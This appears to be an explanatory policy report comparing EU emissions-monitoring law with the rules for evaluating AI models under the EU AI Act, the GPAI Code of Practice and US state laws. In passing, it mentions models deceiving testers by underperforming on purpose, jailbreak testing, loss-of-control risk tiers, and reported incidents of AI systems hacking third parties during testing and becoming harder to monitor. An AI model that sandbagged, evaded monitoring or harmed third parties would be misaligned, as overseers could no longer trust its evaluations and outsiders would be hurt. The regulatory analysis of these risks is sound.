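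The environmental management system is compulsory in any case. It began as one of the best available techniques (BAT). Conclusion 1 for combustion plants lists nine general features of the system and seven specific to the sector. The general features include commitment by senior management and regular comparison with other plants. The sector-specific ones include plans for waste, dust, noise and abnormal operation, and a method for identifying unplanned emissions, such as those from self-igniting coal. An operator may leave out a sector-specific element if an assessment shows it is unnecessary, but must record the decision and the reasons. Article 14a made the system a duty under the directive itself, and requires operators to take account of benchmarks in the BAT conclusions when choosing objectives and indicators. The system's level of detail depends on the size and complexity of the plant.

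### What the simplification proposal would change

The pending amendment to the directive began in December 2025 with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which covers several environmental laws. The European Parliament's summary describes the changes as "limited and targeted". The Council's mandate of June 2026 does not change the wording of Articles 15(2), 15(3) and 18, so the strictest achievable limit would still apply and environmental quality standards would still take priority.

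Most of the cuts are to the management rule. Besides removing the compulsory audit and delaying the deadline, the Council of the European Union would let a company use one management system for several plants in the same Member State. Operators would no longer have to publish information from the system online or produce plans describing how they will transform their plants. Companies that already use a recognised scheme, such as the EU's own Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, would not have to show separately that they meet the directive's list of requirements. Member States could still demand audits of systems outside the recognised schemes.

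Two technical amendments concerning the fixed maximum limits in the annexes show that a concentration limit treats techniques equally only if they produce similar volumes of waste gas. The limits were drafted with conventional combustion in mind. A boiler fed with oxygen-enriched air produces less waste gas, so the same quantity of pollutant is more concentrated, and the plant can exceed a limit without polluting any more than before. Where pure oxygen replaces air completely, the Council would disapply the limits and instead cap the total amount of each pollutant released per year at what the plant would have emitted by complying with them. It would make a similar change for NOx from plants that burn gas with more than 20 per cent hydrogen.

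### All three kinds of rule in one permit

The coal boiler's main duties, sorted by the kind of rule, look like this:

| Duty | Where it comes from | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep NOx below the yearly and daily limits | Article 15(3), conclusion 20 | Result |
| Keep ammonia below its limit | Conclusion 7 | Result, but only with SCR or SNCR |
| Use a combustion process with basic NOx measures | Conclusion 18 | Method, unless the operator shows an equivalent |
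| Reduce noise | Conclusion 17 | Method, with a choice from an open list |
| Measure NOx continuously to a set standard | Conclusion 4 | Method |
| Plan for start-ups, shutdowns and malfunctions | Conclusion 10 | Management |
| Run an environmental management system | Article 14a, conclusion 1 | Management |

Which of the three kinds of rule applies depends on what regulators can measure. NOx has a numerical limit because instruments record it every hour and many plants have supplied comparable data. Noise has a list of methods because the working group attached no level to it. Malfunctions differ between plants and fall outside the normal operation on which the ranges are based, so the operator has to plan for them. Since the 2024 revision, authorities must also set binding limits on water consumption, but the levels set for individual plants for waste and other resources are only indicative.

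A regulator can accept an operator's freedom to choose between SNCR and SCR because the operator has no similar freedom over how to measure the NOx that comes out. A legislator who borrowed only the free choice of technique for AI evaluations would leave out the prescribed measurement method that makes that choice workable.

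## How emissions are measured and compliance is judged

An operator may choose among three ways of reducing nitrogen oxides (NOx) but has very little choice about how to measure them. Conclusion 4 of the European Commission's decision on combustion plants lists the pollutants that operators must monitor, the minimum frequency and, where one exists, the European standard to follow. These EN standards, published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), describe procedures in enough detail for different laboratories to carry them out in the same way. Article 16 of the directive requires authorities to base the monitoring conditions in a permit on the conclusions wherever these apply.

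For the 600 MW boiler burning pulverised coal, with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) installed, the main requirements for emissions to air are:

| Pollutant | Minimum frequency | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| NOx, carbon monoxide | Continuous | Generic EN standards |
| Sulphur dioxide | Continuous | Generic EN standards, EN 14791 |
| Dust | Continuous | Generic EN standards, EN 13284-1 and 13284-2 |
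| Mercury | Continuous | Generic EN standards, EN 14884 |
| Ammonia | Continuous, or yearly if stable | Generic EN standards |
| Gaseous chlorides | Every three months | EN 1911 |
| Gaseous fluorides | Every three months | No EN standard |
| Thirteen other metals and metalloids | Yearly | EN 14385 |
| Sulphur trioxide | Yearly | No EN standard |

Continuous measurement requires an automated instrument permanently installed at the plant. The standard EN 14181 and three parts of EN 15267 apply to these instruments whatever gas they measure.

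The conclusions allow less frequent measurement when a plant's emissions vary little or it seldom runs. An operator whose chloride and fluoride emissions prove stable may test for them only when the fuel changes, but must test at least once a year. A coal plant below 100 MW that runs for fewer than 1,500 hours a year may measure NOx every six months. Operators of some gas turbines may replace the NOx instrument with a predictive system, which calculates emissions from data such as fuel consumption and the air-to-fuel ratio.

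Some entries also specify how the plant must run during the test. For nitrous oxide from circulating fluidised bed boilers, technicians take two sets of measurements each year, one above 70 per cent load and one below. Without that condition, an operator could run the yearly test only at the load where the boiler emits the least.

### Where no European standard exists

If there is no EN standard for a pollutant, the operator must use an international or national one that ensures "data of an equivalent scientific quality". The authority must specify the methodology in the permit, so it has to decide whether a proposed method qualifies. Without a European method for the same pollutant to compare it with, the authority can only check for features that a good standard for any pollutant would provide, such as a known detection limit, a stated uncertainty and evidence that different laboratories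 get similar results.

Conclusion 21 sets an emission range for hydrogen fluoride from coal plants, although there is no European (EN) standard for measuring it. Sulphur trioxide has neither a standard nor a range, but operators with SCR must measure it because the catalyst turns some of the sulphur dioxide in the gas into sulphur trioxide. This requirement is the nearest equivalent in the table to a law that requires AI developers to evaluate their models without setting a level the models must meet.

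### Keeping an automated instrument accurate

An instrument measuring chimney emissions gets dirty and drifts over the years. EN 14181 addresses this in stages. Speziale (2019), in *Workshop on Implementation of BAT Conclusions for Waste Incineration*, summarises them as suitable equipment, correct set-up and ongoing checks that it works correctly, followed by an annual surveillance test.

Before an instrument is installed, its manufacturer has the model tested for suitability under EN 15267, in the laboratory and in the field, to show that its total uncertainty is small enough for checking emissions against the limit.

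After the instrument is installed, a test laboratory calibrates it. Technicians insert their own probe into the chimney and measure the same gas by the standard reference method, the procedure CEN has designated for that pollutant. They collect at least 15 valid pairs of readings over at least three days and fit a line that converts the instrument's signal into a concentration. If the reference method gives 200 mg/Nm³ whenever the instrument gives 190, the line corrects later readings of 190 to 200. The calibration is valid only for roughly the range of concentrations measured during the test. The laboratory must repeat it at least every five years, and sooner after a major change to the plant or the instrument.

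A calibration line can remove a constant bias but not random scatter, so the laboratory also tests variability. It checks that the standard deviation of the differences between the two sets of readings is within the legal maximum. For a NOx limit of 200 mg/Nm³ and a maximum uncertainty of 20 per cent, that maximum is about 20 mg/Nm³.

Between calibrations, the operator regularly checks the instrument with reference materials, usually one gas with none of the pollutant and another with a known amount. The operator plots the results on a control chart, which helps distinguish real drift from ordinary fluctuation. Every year the test laboratory returns to take at least five more parallel measurements and check whether the calibration line is still valid and whether the scatter has grown.

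The procedure depends on the laboratory, which the operator usually hires. Laboratories usually meet the quality control rule in Article 16(3) of the European Union's directive through accreditation under EN ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. An accredited laboratory must have a procedure for estimating uncertainty and should be able to state it for every result it reports, according to the European Commission's *Article 15a of the IED 2.0* (2024), a letter to the forum that advises on the directive.

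### Correcting for oxygen

A calibrated reading is not yet comparable with a limit. Burning uses up oxygen, and any air that enters beyond what the fuel needs dilutes the exhaust gas, so the oxygen left in the gas shows how dilute it is. The conclusions give a formula for converting a reading to the reference oxygen content:

corrected concentration = measured concentration × (21 − reference oxygen) ÷ (21 − measured oxygen)

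Suppose the boiler's instrument gives a daily average of 180 mg/Nm³ of NOx in dry gas, with oxygen steady at 8 per cent. The reference oxygen level for solid fuels is 6 per cent, so the corrected figure is 180 × (21 − 6) ÷ (21 − 8), or about 208 mg/Nm³, where 21 is the approximate percentage of oxygen in air. If the permit has a daily limit of 200 mg/Nm³, the upper end of the range for a boiler of this age, the corrected figure is above the limit even though the uncorrected reading is below it.

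The oxygen meter matters as much as the NOx meter. If it read 7.5 per cent when the true figure was 8, the corrected result would be exactly 200 and the breach would go undetected. Conclusion 3 therefore requires operators to monitor oxygen, temperature, pressure and, unless they dry the sample first, water vapour. At 10 per cent moisture, the same 180 mg per cubic metre in dry gas would read as only 162 in wet gas.

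The reference oxygen level is 3 per cent for boilers burning liquid or gaseous fuels and 15 per cent for gas turbines and engines. By the formula, a turbine emitting 50 mg/Nm³ at 15 per cent oxygen is equivalent to a gas boiler emitting 150 mg/Nm³ at 3 per cent. Comparing the two figures without their reference conditions would make the turbine seem three times cleaner.

### Why adding air does not help

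The same formula makes dilution with air pointless. If gas with 208 mg/Nm³ of NOx at 6 per cent oxygen is mixed with an equal volume of clean air, the concentration falls to 104, but the oxygen rises to 13.5 per cent, halfway between 6 and 21. The correction multiplies 104 by 15 ÷ 7.5 and gives 208 again. The result is the same for any amount of air, because the air reduces the concentration and the term (21 − measured oxygen) by the same factor.

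The formula does not correct for every kind of dilution. If an operator merged the gas with cleaner exhaust from another unit at 6 per cent oxygen, the concentration would fall, but the oxygen content would not show this. Waste water has no oxygen correction, so an operator could halve the concentration of a pollutant by adding an equal amount of clean water. Article 15(1) covers these cases by not counting dilution. A limit is meant to reduce the amount of pollutant released, which dilution does not change.

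Because treatment removes the pollutant, the authority may take its effect into account when setting the limit for a plant that sends its waste water to a treatment works elsewhere. Among other conditions, the operator must ensure that the pollutants do not interfere with the works and that the works is equipped to remove them.

### How measurement uncertainty can change the verdict

The corrected reading of 208 is an estimate, and the true average could be a little below 200. EU law resolves this doubt in the operator's favour by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty before comparing the result with the limit. A large boiler has two limits, and the size of the allowance depends on which one the result is being compared with.

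Annex V of the directive sets fixed emission limits for large combustion plants. As Pollution Solutions Online explains, they are a minimum standard for NOx, sulphur dioxide and dust, and for carbon monoxide from gas-fired plants. Part 3 of the annex caps the uncertainty of a single measured result, expressed as a 95 per cent confidence interval, at a percentage of the limit: 10 per cent for carbon monoxide, 20 per cent for sulphur dioxide and NOx, and 30 per cent for dust. It also requires the authority to subtract that interval from the hourly and daily averages. Read literally, this means subtracting the full percentage, however accurate the instrument is.

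The Annex V limit for NOx from an existing coal boiler of this size is also 200 mg/Nm³. Twenty per cent of that is 40, and subtracting it from 208 gives a "validated" average of 168.

Annex V also allows daily and hourly averages to exceed the limit. Under Part 4, no validated monthly average may exceed it, but daily averages may reach 110 per cent of it, and only 95 per cent of the hourly averages in a year have to stay below 200 per cent of it. A measured daily average of 260 would therefore comply, because subtracting 40 leaves 220. If the boiler runs for 5,000 hours a year, 250 of the hourly averages may be above 400 even after the deduction.

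These percentages apply to the fixed limits in Annex V. The daily limit in the boiler's permit comes from the range for the best available techniques (BAT), and the original directive provided no equivalent method for such limits. National authorities developed different practices. A regulator who applied the Annex V percentage would find that the boiler complied, while one who compared the uncorrected 208 with the permit would find a breach.

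### Article 15a and the planned common method

The 2024 revision added Article 15a to end this disparity. The article caps any correction to a measurement at "the measurement uncertainty of the measuring method". It also required the Commission to adopt, by 1 September 2026, a common method for calculating validated averages and treating uncertainty and the frequency of breaches. It is unclear whether the Commission met that deadline, and its November 2024 letter remains the best guide to what it intended.

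An article in Envirotech Online distinguishes the uncertainty of a method, which helps an authority decide whether the method is good enough to use, from the uncertainty of a measured value, which the authority needs when it compares that value with a limit. The wording of Article 15a suggests the uncertainty of the method. The European Commission planned instead to subtract the expanded uncertainty of the measured value, at 95 per cent confidence. The maximum permissible uncertainty would serve only to check whether a measurement was acceptable.

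No standard yet gives a complete method for calculating the uncertainty of a continuous instrument. The substitute proposed in the letter is the standard deviation of the differences between the instrument and the reference method in the calibration test. The Commission conceded that this is not the instrument's true uncertainty, partly because errors in the reference method also contribute to the differences.

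For a 95 per cent interval, the deduction would be about 1.96 times that standard deviation. The outcome for the boiler could be any of these:

| Basis for the deduction | Deduction, mg/Nm³ | Result, mg/Nm³ | Against a limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 208 | Breach |
| Instrument with a standard deviation of 3 | 6 | 202 | Breach |
| Instrument with a standard deviation of 6 | 12 | 196 | Complies |
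| Annex V percentage | 40 | 168 | Complies |

The planned method would therefore be much stricter than the Annex V percentage, but it would still reward imprecision. Of two operators with identical emissions, the one with the less precise instrument would comply. The calibration and variability tests limit this advantage, but an operator whose instrument passes them gains nothing by buying a better one.

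The uncertainty to subtract also depends on the averaging period, because random errors partly cancel when an operator averages many readings. If each hourly value had an independent error with a standard deviation of 6, the 95 per cent uncertainty of a 24-hour average would be about 2.4, not 12, and the boiler would be in breach at 205. Errors from a faulty calibration do not cancel, so the true uncertainty would lie between 2.4 and 12. Subtracting 12 from every hourly value before averaging would in effect raise a yearly limit by 12, even though most of the random error would have cancelled. The letter promised a procedure for getting from short-term to long-term averages but did not describe it.

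Periodic measurements need other conventions, which the Commission also intended to set. Suppose one ammonia sample measures 4 mg/Nm³ and two fall below the detection limit of 2. The average is 1.3 if the authority counts the two low results as zero, 2 if it counts them as half the detection limit, and 2.7 if it counts them as the full limit. The method would also have to cover outliers and, where the conclusions do not specify it, the minimum number of samples.

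These choices all affect how strict a limit is, but none of them appears in the published emission range. Subtracting the uncertainty from the result also determines who bears the risk of error, because the authority finds a breach only when it is fairly sure of one. A legislature that wanted AI developers to show that a model was below a dangerous level would have to add the uncertainty instead.

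Under Article 15a, an operator who demonstrates compliance with the BAT-based limit for a pollutant in normal operation is also deemed to comply with the corresponding Annex V limit.

### Operators measure their own emissions

Most of the data come from the operators, who own the instruments and must send the authority their results at least once a year. The authority checks this self-monitoring as part of its inspections, and the directive requires a site visit every one to three years, depending on the risk the plant poses. IMPEL's guidance for inspectors includes monitoring by operators in assessing compliance, and repeats earlier advice that operators and authorities should both understand the objectives of the monitoring before it begins.

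Prescribed methods make falsification harder, since an operator would have to deceive the test laboratory during the parallel measurements or alter the data afterwards. They are less effective against neglect, because calibrating an instrument does not correct an alarm set to an old limit. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Avfallsforbrenningsanlegg er kontrollert* (September 2026) reported on inspections of ten waste incinerators in Norway, which applies the same BAT conclusions. The operators largely had their emission limits under control, but inspectors found some serious cases in which plants had repeated earlier breaches. Some plants had not updated their measurement programmes to current requirements. Many have automatic alarms that warn staff when emissions approach a limit, yet the findings suggested that routines and systems did not always reflect the limits in force, almost three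 years after new BAT-based limits took effect.

An operator could also benefit from an instrument that fails when emissions are high, because hours in which it is faulty or under maintenance do not count towards the averages. For the fixed limits, Annex V discards any day with more than three invalid hours. If an operator has more than ten such days in a year, the authority must require it to make the instrument more reliable.

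### Hours that do not count

Compliance with the BAT-based limits is judged only on normal operation, so the result depends on which hours count as normal. Suppose the boiler runs normally for 5,000 hours a year at an average of 144 mg/Nm³ and spends another 300 hours starting up at an average of 400. Its average over all 5,300 hours is 158, above the yearly limit of 150, but the start-up hours are excluded, so its official average is 144 and it meets the limit.

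A 2012 Commission decision defines when start-up ends and shutdown begins at combustion plants. If a plant's emission control equipment breaks down and normal operation cannot be restored within 24 hours, Article 37 of the directive requires the operator to reduce or stop operations. The plant may not run without that equipment for more than 120 hours in any twelve months, with certain exceptions to protect energy supplies. The Commission intended to leave the general definition of normal operation out of its compliance method because it considered the possible situations too different between sectors. Authorities will therefore continue to rely on the sector documents and the terms of each permit.

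### At the limits of measurement

Lower emission limits are harder to check because part of an instrument's error stays the same size however clean the gas is. An error of 2 mg/Nm³ is 1 per cent of a NOx limit of 200 mg/Nm³ but 67 per cent of an ammonia concentration of 3 mg/Nm³, which is around the lower end of the ammonia range. The Commission proposed in its letter that if the uncertainty of such a measurement exceeded the permitted maximum, this should be stated in the compliance report and the authority could decide how much weight to give the result.

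Industry has used the difficulty of measuring very low concentrations to argue about the emission ranges. CEWEP's *INERIS report on accuracy of air emissions measurement* presents a study of how reliable such measurements are, which three waste-industry associations commissioned from INERIS, a French research institute. CEWEP, which represents waste-to-energy plants, argued that the review of the incineration sector should take the monitoring problem into account before continuing. Its members gain from higher limits, but the difficulty is real. EURAMET, the association of Europe's national measurement institutes, notes that the reference methods for some pollutants lack validation and that no European guidance exists on combining uncertainties when some are close to the detection limit.

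EURAMET also describes PFAS, a group of pollutants for which almost everything in conclusion 4 is missing. Researchers have linked these long-lasting synthetic chemicals to cancer and to liver and kidney disease. Little is known about which industrial processes emit them or at what concentrations, and no European method exists for measuring the emissions. Without measurements, an authority can hardly tell whether a plant emits enough PFAS to need a permit limit. If it set a limit anyway, it would have to choose a measurement method and write it into the permit. Another authority might choose a different method, and the same numerical limit in two permits could then allow different amounts of pollution.

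## What current AI laws and codes require of model evaluations

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers (the companies that place models on the market) to test their general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" by standardised methods, although Europe has no agreed standard for such tests. Systemic risk is a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

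The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Emissions law similarly uses thermal input to decide which power stations it covers, but it then sets an emission range for them. The AI Act has no equivalent range. Its threshold for coverage may also be out of date. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

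### Article 55 and the missing standard

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. This is a method rule because it prescribes how providers test but not what results the tests must show.

The remaining duties in Article 55(1) are of other kinds. Point (b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, is a management rule. Point (c), the duty to track and report serious incidents, is mainly one too. Point (d) requires a result, an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but describes it only in very general terms.

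The protocols in point (a) would most naturally come from a harmonised standard, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it has met the legal duties the standard covers. Until one is published, Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice. Providers that use neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

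No harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose AI models appears to exist as of December 2026. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, has concentrated on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, still works from the code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026) that the Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters in another way.

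Emissions law falls back on international or national standards where no European one exists. Article 55 has no such fallback, so most of the detail on how to evaluate a model comes from a voluntary document.

### The legal weight of the Code of Practice

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in July 2025. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security, each divided into measures, and its appendices contain most of the rules on testing. Companies choose whether to sign it.

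A signatory to the Code can show more easily that it complies, but the AI Office could still find it in breach. Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity, and the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the protection when it describes a presumption of conformity as a strong incentive to sign.

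### "At least state-of-the-art"

Before placing a model on the market, signatories must complete a full assessment of its systemic risks. Measure 3.2 requires the evaluations in that assessment to be at least state of the art, suit the model and the risk, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The measure gives examples of methods, such as question sets and studies of how much a model helps human novices, but prescribes none of them. Between full assessments, signatories can run lighter tests at trigger points they choose.

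The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods providers accept as best at a given time. An evaluation could therefore be state of the art before most companies have used it. Emissions law is more conservative, because its best available techniques must already be viable for the sector. The AI definition adapts as the technology changes, but this means a provider cannot look up what it has to do.

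The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, offered a way to settle disputes over which evaluations are state of the art. It defined them as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. It excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models score too highly to be told apart, and any method that the AI Office had listed as insufficiently rigorous. The final Code omits both the appeal to majority opinion and the list.

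The exception is in the first recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, which states that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A provider might use the exception for a small model that does no better than chance on elementary biology questions, although it would be hard to rule out risk conclusively this way because a low score can also result from weak elicitation. Measure 3.2 does not repeat the exception, so a provider that relied on it would be using a recital to limit a commitment that is written without exceptions.

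Another recital would reward providers who find more efficient ways to achieve equal or better safety. Power station operators are similarly free to use an unlisted technique, but they can prove with an emissions reading that it performs well enough.

### Risk tiers that each provider defines

Measure 4.1 comes closest to setting a level of danger. It requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and include at least one that the model has not reached. For some risks, a provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but the Code requires tiers for four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

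Each provider writes its own tiers. In a template from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a suggested unacceptable tier for cyber offence is a model that can autonomously carry out attacks of the sophistication and scale usually associated with states, at roughly the cost of employing human experts or less. The template allows developers to change this wording. The wording contains no test score, and such a tier is probably not measurable in any strict sense.

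Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Together, the two measures require a result but let the regulated company choose it. The equivalent in emissions law would be a permit that let the operator set its own limit, provided it explained the figure to the authority and then complied with it.

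The company chooses its own tiers, but it must justify them in a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework internally. It may revise the framework later, and could raise a tier that its models were about to reach, but must log what it changed and why. The tiers must also be "appropriate", which gives the AI Office a basis for objecting to a lax one. Without a published range for comparison, the Office would have to argue from first principles or from what other companies had written.

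Signatories must also apply a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments, including under-elicitation, and for safeguards that people might circumvent. The margin counts uncertainty against the company, whereas emissions law subtracts it from measured emissions, which favours the operator. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, and it accepts risk estimates as imprecise as "moderate" or "critical".

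### What Appendix 3 requires of a test

Appendix 3 sets quality standards for the evaluation. Tests in a full assessment must have internal validity, meaning the results are accurate in the test setting, and external validity, meaning the results are a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside it. The tests must also be reproducible, so that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

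The test must achieve these results, but the provider may design it. The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate internal validity, such as large enough samples, statistical power and measures to keep test questions out of the training data, but it sets no figures. The AI Office could object that a study with only 20 novices in each group, like the one described earlier, lacked statistical power, but the Code does not specify how much is enough.

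The rules on elicitation are more concrete. The provider must use techniques that minimise the risk that testing fails to show all the model can do, or that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. At a minimum, the provider must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's risk scenarios. It must also match the tools and software the model will have in expected use. A developer that plans to sell a coding agent with internet access therefore cannot test only a bare chat model.

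Appendix 3.3 requires a provider to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more it relies on that safeguard to call its risks acceptable. The testing must cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) and further training intended to remove the safeguard.

The appendix also requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the subject. The Code's suggested qualifications are a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Teams must have adequate computing power and staff and, as appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example suitable for most risks and methods. These are method rules about resources, and an official could check them without understanding the test.

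Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless the provider can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. A provider is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then treat the lack of external testing as an additional source of uncertainty.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable model version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who comply with certain conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

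The AI Office learns much of this from the model report, which a signatory normally submits by the time it places a model on the market. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and explain how the signatory ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples would expose a model that refused every question or a broken scoring program, but would seldom reveal an error affecting one answer in fifty.

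The Code's rules on protecting a model from theft follow the structure of BAT conclusions more closely than its rules on testing do. The glossary describes in some detail one kind of attacker that the protection must withstand: a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. Appendix 4 then pairs each objective with specific measures. For instance, to prevent unauthorised access to stored model parameters, the provider should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate. The provider may depart from most of these measures if an alternative achieves the same objective. Cybersecurity already had an established body of practice that the drafters could list.

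### The numerical targets that the drafters dropped

The second draft had gone further towards numbers by attaching "potential key performance indicators" to many measures, with a target for each. The targets were stricter for the highest risk tier than for lower tiers.

| What the indicator measured | Target | Nearest duty in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-tier evaluations re-run every six months | 100% | Six-monthly report updates for the most capable models, with exceptions |
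| Highest-tier evaluations that are state of the art | 80% | All those in a full assessment |
| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | All those in a full assessment |
| Highest-tier evaluations that have been reproduced | 50% | Evaluations must be reproducible |
| Evaluations that report their uncertainty | 100% | No express duty for each result |
| Engineering hours spent on elicitation, relative to the largest non-safety project | 75% | Match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers |

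All these indicators concerned the quality of testing or the effort put into it, and none limited how dangerous a model could be. In emissions law terms, the drafters were considering a numerical standard for monitoring without an emission limit value.

In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped the indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. It said not to expect them in the final version either. The drafters moved some of the indicators into the main text of the measures, according to *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

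The chairs gave no separate explanation for the decision. They said the whole draft was meant to streamline and simplify the Code, and one of their general principles was that measures should be hard to circumvent, partly by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that they also stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility as the technology evolves. Providers had lobbied against the indicators, arguing that they were burdensome and likely to hold back better practices, but it is unclear how much this influenced the chairs.

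The worry about proxies was justified for several of the targets. Suppose five of a provider's eight evaluations have high validity. That is 62.5 per cent, below the target of 75 per cent. If the provider leaves two of the weaker evaluations out of its report, the share rises to five in six, or 83 per cent, and it meets the target while reporting less evidence. Hours spent on elicitation are also easy to inflate, and a skilled team may need fewer of them.

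The target for reporting uncertainty does not have this weakness, because a provider can meet it only by giving an error estimate for every result. Monitoring standards in emissions law also depend on error estimates. The second draft's main text also committed signatories to report the level of uncertainty in their results. The final Code calls for them to allow for uncertainty in the safety margin and to explain uncertainties about how people will use the model, but it does not expressly require an error estimate for each evaluation.

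On paper, the change made some duties stricter. The final Code expects every evaluation in a full assessment to be state of the art and valid, while the draft would have accepted 80 or 75 per cent. But a breach of a duty that covers every evaluation and has no agreed test is harder to prove than a missed percentage. The draft's percentages would have raised the same difficulty, because someone would still have had to decide which evaluations were valid.

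### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The power to evaluate models matters most here because it would let the AI Office run its own test if it doubted a provider's.

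So far the Office has mostly requested information. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, under the heading "Simple request for information". Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

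The requests followed the summer's disclosures that AI systems had hacked third parties during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked about OpenAI's incidents in September, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

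Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Dangerous-capability tests often take place during that period. The Code calls for signatories to manage risk throughout development, but a voluntary commitment cannot extend the Act's scope.

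By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results for itself.

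In their 2025 statement in the European Commission's publication, the chairs had similarly called for 100 staff in the unit responsible for AI safety and for regular updates to the Code, perhaps every two years. The EU's revised guidance on BAT reference documents allows up to eight years between versions.

The Office has also begun to define who may act as an external evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the discussion. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from the provider's financial, managerial or operational influence. It serves a similar purpose to accreditation for emissions laboratories, but it concentrates on the evaluator, while accreditation also covers a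 laboratory's procedures. The Office describes its views as provisional while the field develops.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These figures do not specify which test results would show that a model could cause such harm.

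SB 53 is therefore largely a management rule with a duty to publish. The developer's framework must describe how it takes national and international standards into account and how it uses third parties, but the developer does not have to follow any particular standard or hire an evaluator. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

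New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have set a general rule about results by forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced most of this with duties modelled on California's. New York's law requires developers to report safety incidents sooner than California's does, within 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

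### Federal bills and the White House accord

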